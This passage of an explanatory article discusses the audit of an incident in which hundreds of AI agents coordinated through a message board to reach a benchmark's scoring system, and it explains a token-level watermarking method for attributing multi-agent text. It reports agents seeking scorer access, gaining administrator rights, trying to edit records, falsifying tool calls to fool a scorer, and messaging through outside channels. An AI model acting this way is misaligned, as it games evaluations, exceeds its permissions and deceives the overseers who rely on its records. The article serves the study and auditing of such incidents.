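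Wijk and colleagues conclude from the final test that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. Some of the missing messages appeared up to three and a half hours after the writer's transcript ended, and others came from periods lost when an agent's workspace restarted. A separate estimate put the loss from restarts at 3 to 4%, which is consistent with the sample. Because the sample had 100 messages, sampling error alone means the share of messages whose writing action is in the transcripts could be anywhere from about 86 to 97%.

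OpenAI chose the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the later set, it took the relevant models' transcripts from the week of the incident that mentioned the board. The broader rule is safer, because an agent's transcript can contain important instructions to other agents without any sign of an intrusion.

The test also led OpenAI to give the investigators more data. In early August they had asked for broader data, but told OpenAI they could proceed without it if they described the limitation. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take substantial time. After the investigators' next draft said that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI confirmed this and supplied the larger set. The investigators could then trace almost any message to its writer, and only then could they work out how the agents' large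 joint projects had developed.

A test that searches for writers would not detect a missing transcript from an agent that read the board but never wrote to it, because that agent would never turn up in the sample. The test also can't detect messages sent somewhere else.

### One coordinator and nine of thirty agents

One agent, the coordinator, assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which delegated parts of it further. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. They also estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but this figure is uncertain because it combines counts from two ways of identifying assignments.

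This is good evidence that the coordinator influenced the group, but it doesn't measure how much. Agents may not have carried out the assignments they received, and those that did might have done the same work anyway. Many agents were already working on these projects when the coordinator began to assign them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and many had similar tasks, so they could easily have had the same ideas independently. The count could also understate the coordinator's influence, since agents may have read its messages and changed their plans without receiving an assignment.

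Measuring the effect of the coordinator's messages would require replaying the agents with those messages withheld or replaced. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. With access, they would still have had to restore the message board, the other agents and the outside websites the agents had used.

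An analysis agent used the agents' reasoning to tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about how the benchmark scored them, or access to the scoring system, and 25 as following a direct assignment or a division of labour. The tags could overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely, but they suggest that most of the agents had reasons to join that didn't depend on an order.

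Even when an auditor can identify who wrote a message, who read it and how the reader responded, it can remain uncertain whether the message changed what the reader did. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The first agent read the veto, wrote "Clear VETO, do not email" in its reasoning, and seems to have complied. But it had already worried that the email might look like social engineering, so it might have dropped the idea without the veto.

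The investigators also had a model rate each message from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did. At the height of the attack, about 60% of all messages and files concerned Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of the highest-rated messages. The ratings are useful for deciding what to read first, but nobody tested what the reader would have done without each message. Imagined removal, where a model estimates how a team would have done without one of its agents, has the same weakness.

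### Other channels and altered records

The agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board contained at least 95% of the unauthorized communication that went through the same internal system. Wijk and colleagues consider this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. They also found agents exchanging information through outside services, though their scans of the transcripts suggest that these other routes carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

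The copy of the board may not be entirely reliable either. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw them succeed. But OpenAI made the copy on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators had no transcripts from that later period, so they couldn't rule out changes to the record.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agent had falsified. The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But their search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher. More thorough falsification might leave no evidence. Auditors could compare the transcripts with logs from the servers that the agents contacted,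 provided the agents couldn't alter those logs too.

### AI agents as analysts

The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The investigators checked samples by hand but often had to rely on the agents' conclusions.

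Some of those conclusions were wrong. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Greenblatt wrote that its output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

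GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

Given these problems, the findings about who wrote what seem more reliable than those about motives. If an analysis agent reports that a certain action wrote a certain message, a person can check the transcript, but a claim about why hundreds of agents joined the attack is much harder to verify.

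### Who decided what the investigators could see

The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all their data came from July 7 or later. They didn't examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training produced the behaviour, or what the agents did after July 13. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100.

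Critics argue that OpenAI had too much control. The Indian Express reported that the company had dictated the terms and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days, so the full story might not have come out. Mother Jones made a similar objection to OpenAI's later plan for assessments by four outside groups, including METR. OpenAI can often approve the research teams' members and choose which employees they speak to. The magazine argues that the company wouldn't have the final say over so much of what an independent investigation covers.

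METR also received less access than its own standard calls for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for investigators to be able to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and eventually got nearly complete transcripts of the main activity, but they couldn't run the main model, and questions about training were out of scope.

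The investigators nevertheless describe OpenAI as forthcoming. It invited them back twice, and they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions mentioned in the report. They took no payment. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The critics' objections apply most strongly to what the investigation left out, and give less reason to doubt the tracing of messages, for which the investigators published their error rates and disclosed the early shortage of data.

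### Marking each agent's text

An auditor may have no logs. If someone pastes a team's answer into an email, for example, the agents' names and the record of their messages are left out. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recover which agent wrote which part from the text alone. The method, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), gives each agent a secret key and uses it to leave a statistical signal in the agent's choice of words.

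Before the model samples each token, IET slightly changes the scores of the possible tokens:

1. A secret function of the agent's identity and the last few tokens determines how to shuffle the vocabulary.
2. The system raises some scores and lowers others, following a fixed pattern that belongs to this agent.
3. It reverses the shuffle and samples a token as usual.

Because the shuffle depends on the preceding tokens, the agent doesn't favour the same words everywhere. An auditor with the keys can repeat the shuffles and check whose pattern fits the text. Let $y_j$ be the token at position $j$, $\pi_{a,j}$ the shuffle that agent $a$ would have used there, and $k_a$ that agent's pattern. The token's score for agent $a$, and the average over a window of $w$ tokens starting at position $t$, are

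$$x_j(a) = k_a\big[\pi_{a,j}(y_j)\big], \qquad f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that window. To find where one agent's text ends and another's begins, the method tracks the gap between the highest and second-highest averages. It adds up how far this gap departs from its usual size and places a boundary where the total is largest, provided that total exceeds a threshold. It then attributes each segment to the agent whose signal dominates it.

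The signal is hard to detect in short texts. Suppose a pattern consists of equal numbers of +1s and −1s, and an agent's tokens land on +1 60% of the time. Its average score is then 0.2, while other agents' text averages 0. Over 400 tokens, chance moves the average by about 0.05, so the signal stands out. Over ten tokens, about the length of the discount rule in the notebook, chance moves it by about 0.32, which is more than the signal itself.

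Nian and colleagues tested IET on conversations among four to six agents arranged in a star, a chain or a tree. The table gives the share of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent, with the range across the three arrangements.

| Method | Four agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| IET | 95.1–95.7% | 94.2–94.9% |
| Classifier based on word use | 82.8–83.5% | 80.1–82.8% |
| Word use, with the true boundaries given | 90.8–91.7% | 90.4–92.7% |
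| GPT-5 mini | 30.6–32.1% | 19.2–21.1% |

GPT-5 mini did little better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four agents and 17% with six. The third row shows that these agents used distinctive vocabulary, so an auditor who knew the boundaries could identify most of them without any hidden signal. IET should have a larger advantage when agents write alike. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders hardly affected its accuracy.

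Restoring the agents' names helped less with finding the cause of a failure. The researchers removed the names from the Who&When logs, used IET to restore them, and ran the three prompting methods for attributing failures. Each cell gives the accuracy in identifying the responsible agent, then the accuracy in identifying the step.

| Log | All-at-once | Step-by-step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
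| Original | 54.3% / 12.5% | 35.2% / 25.5% | 44.1% / 24.0% |
| Names removed | 5.2% / 12.2% | 0.0% / 10.3% | 0.0% / 3.2% |
| Names restored by IET | 26.5% / 11.8% | 23.8% / 15.2% | 22.2% / 2.4% |
| Boundaries damaged | 25.5% / 15.7% | 36.0% / 14.4% | 32.5% / 1.6% |
| Boundaries restored by IET | 38.7% / 6.5% | 27.0% / 9.0% | 36.5% / 2.4% |

Without names, the methods could hardly identify the right agent, so some improvement was to be expected. IET recovered about half of the original agent accuracy for all-at-once and binary search, and about two thirds for step-by-step. When the boundaries were damaged instead, using IET lowered step accuracy for all-at-once and step-by-step and left it at about 2% for binary search.

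IET also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and whoever runs the models must be able to change their token scores. The tests covered missing names, damaged boundaries and redaction, but not thoroughly reworded text. IET would have missed much of the traffic on the Hugging Face message board, because most entries were file fragments encoded by a program, not words chosen by an agent.

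The method can identify an author, but it can't show who read a message or whether the message changed anything. Nian and colleagues note that it recovers the order of segments in a text, which may differ from the pattern of communication between agents. If the checker wrote the final $306 invoice, IET would correctly identify the checker as its author. The notebook entry and the planner's message don't appear in the invoice, so an auditor with only the invoice couldn't trace the mistake back to them.
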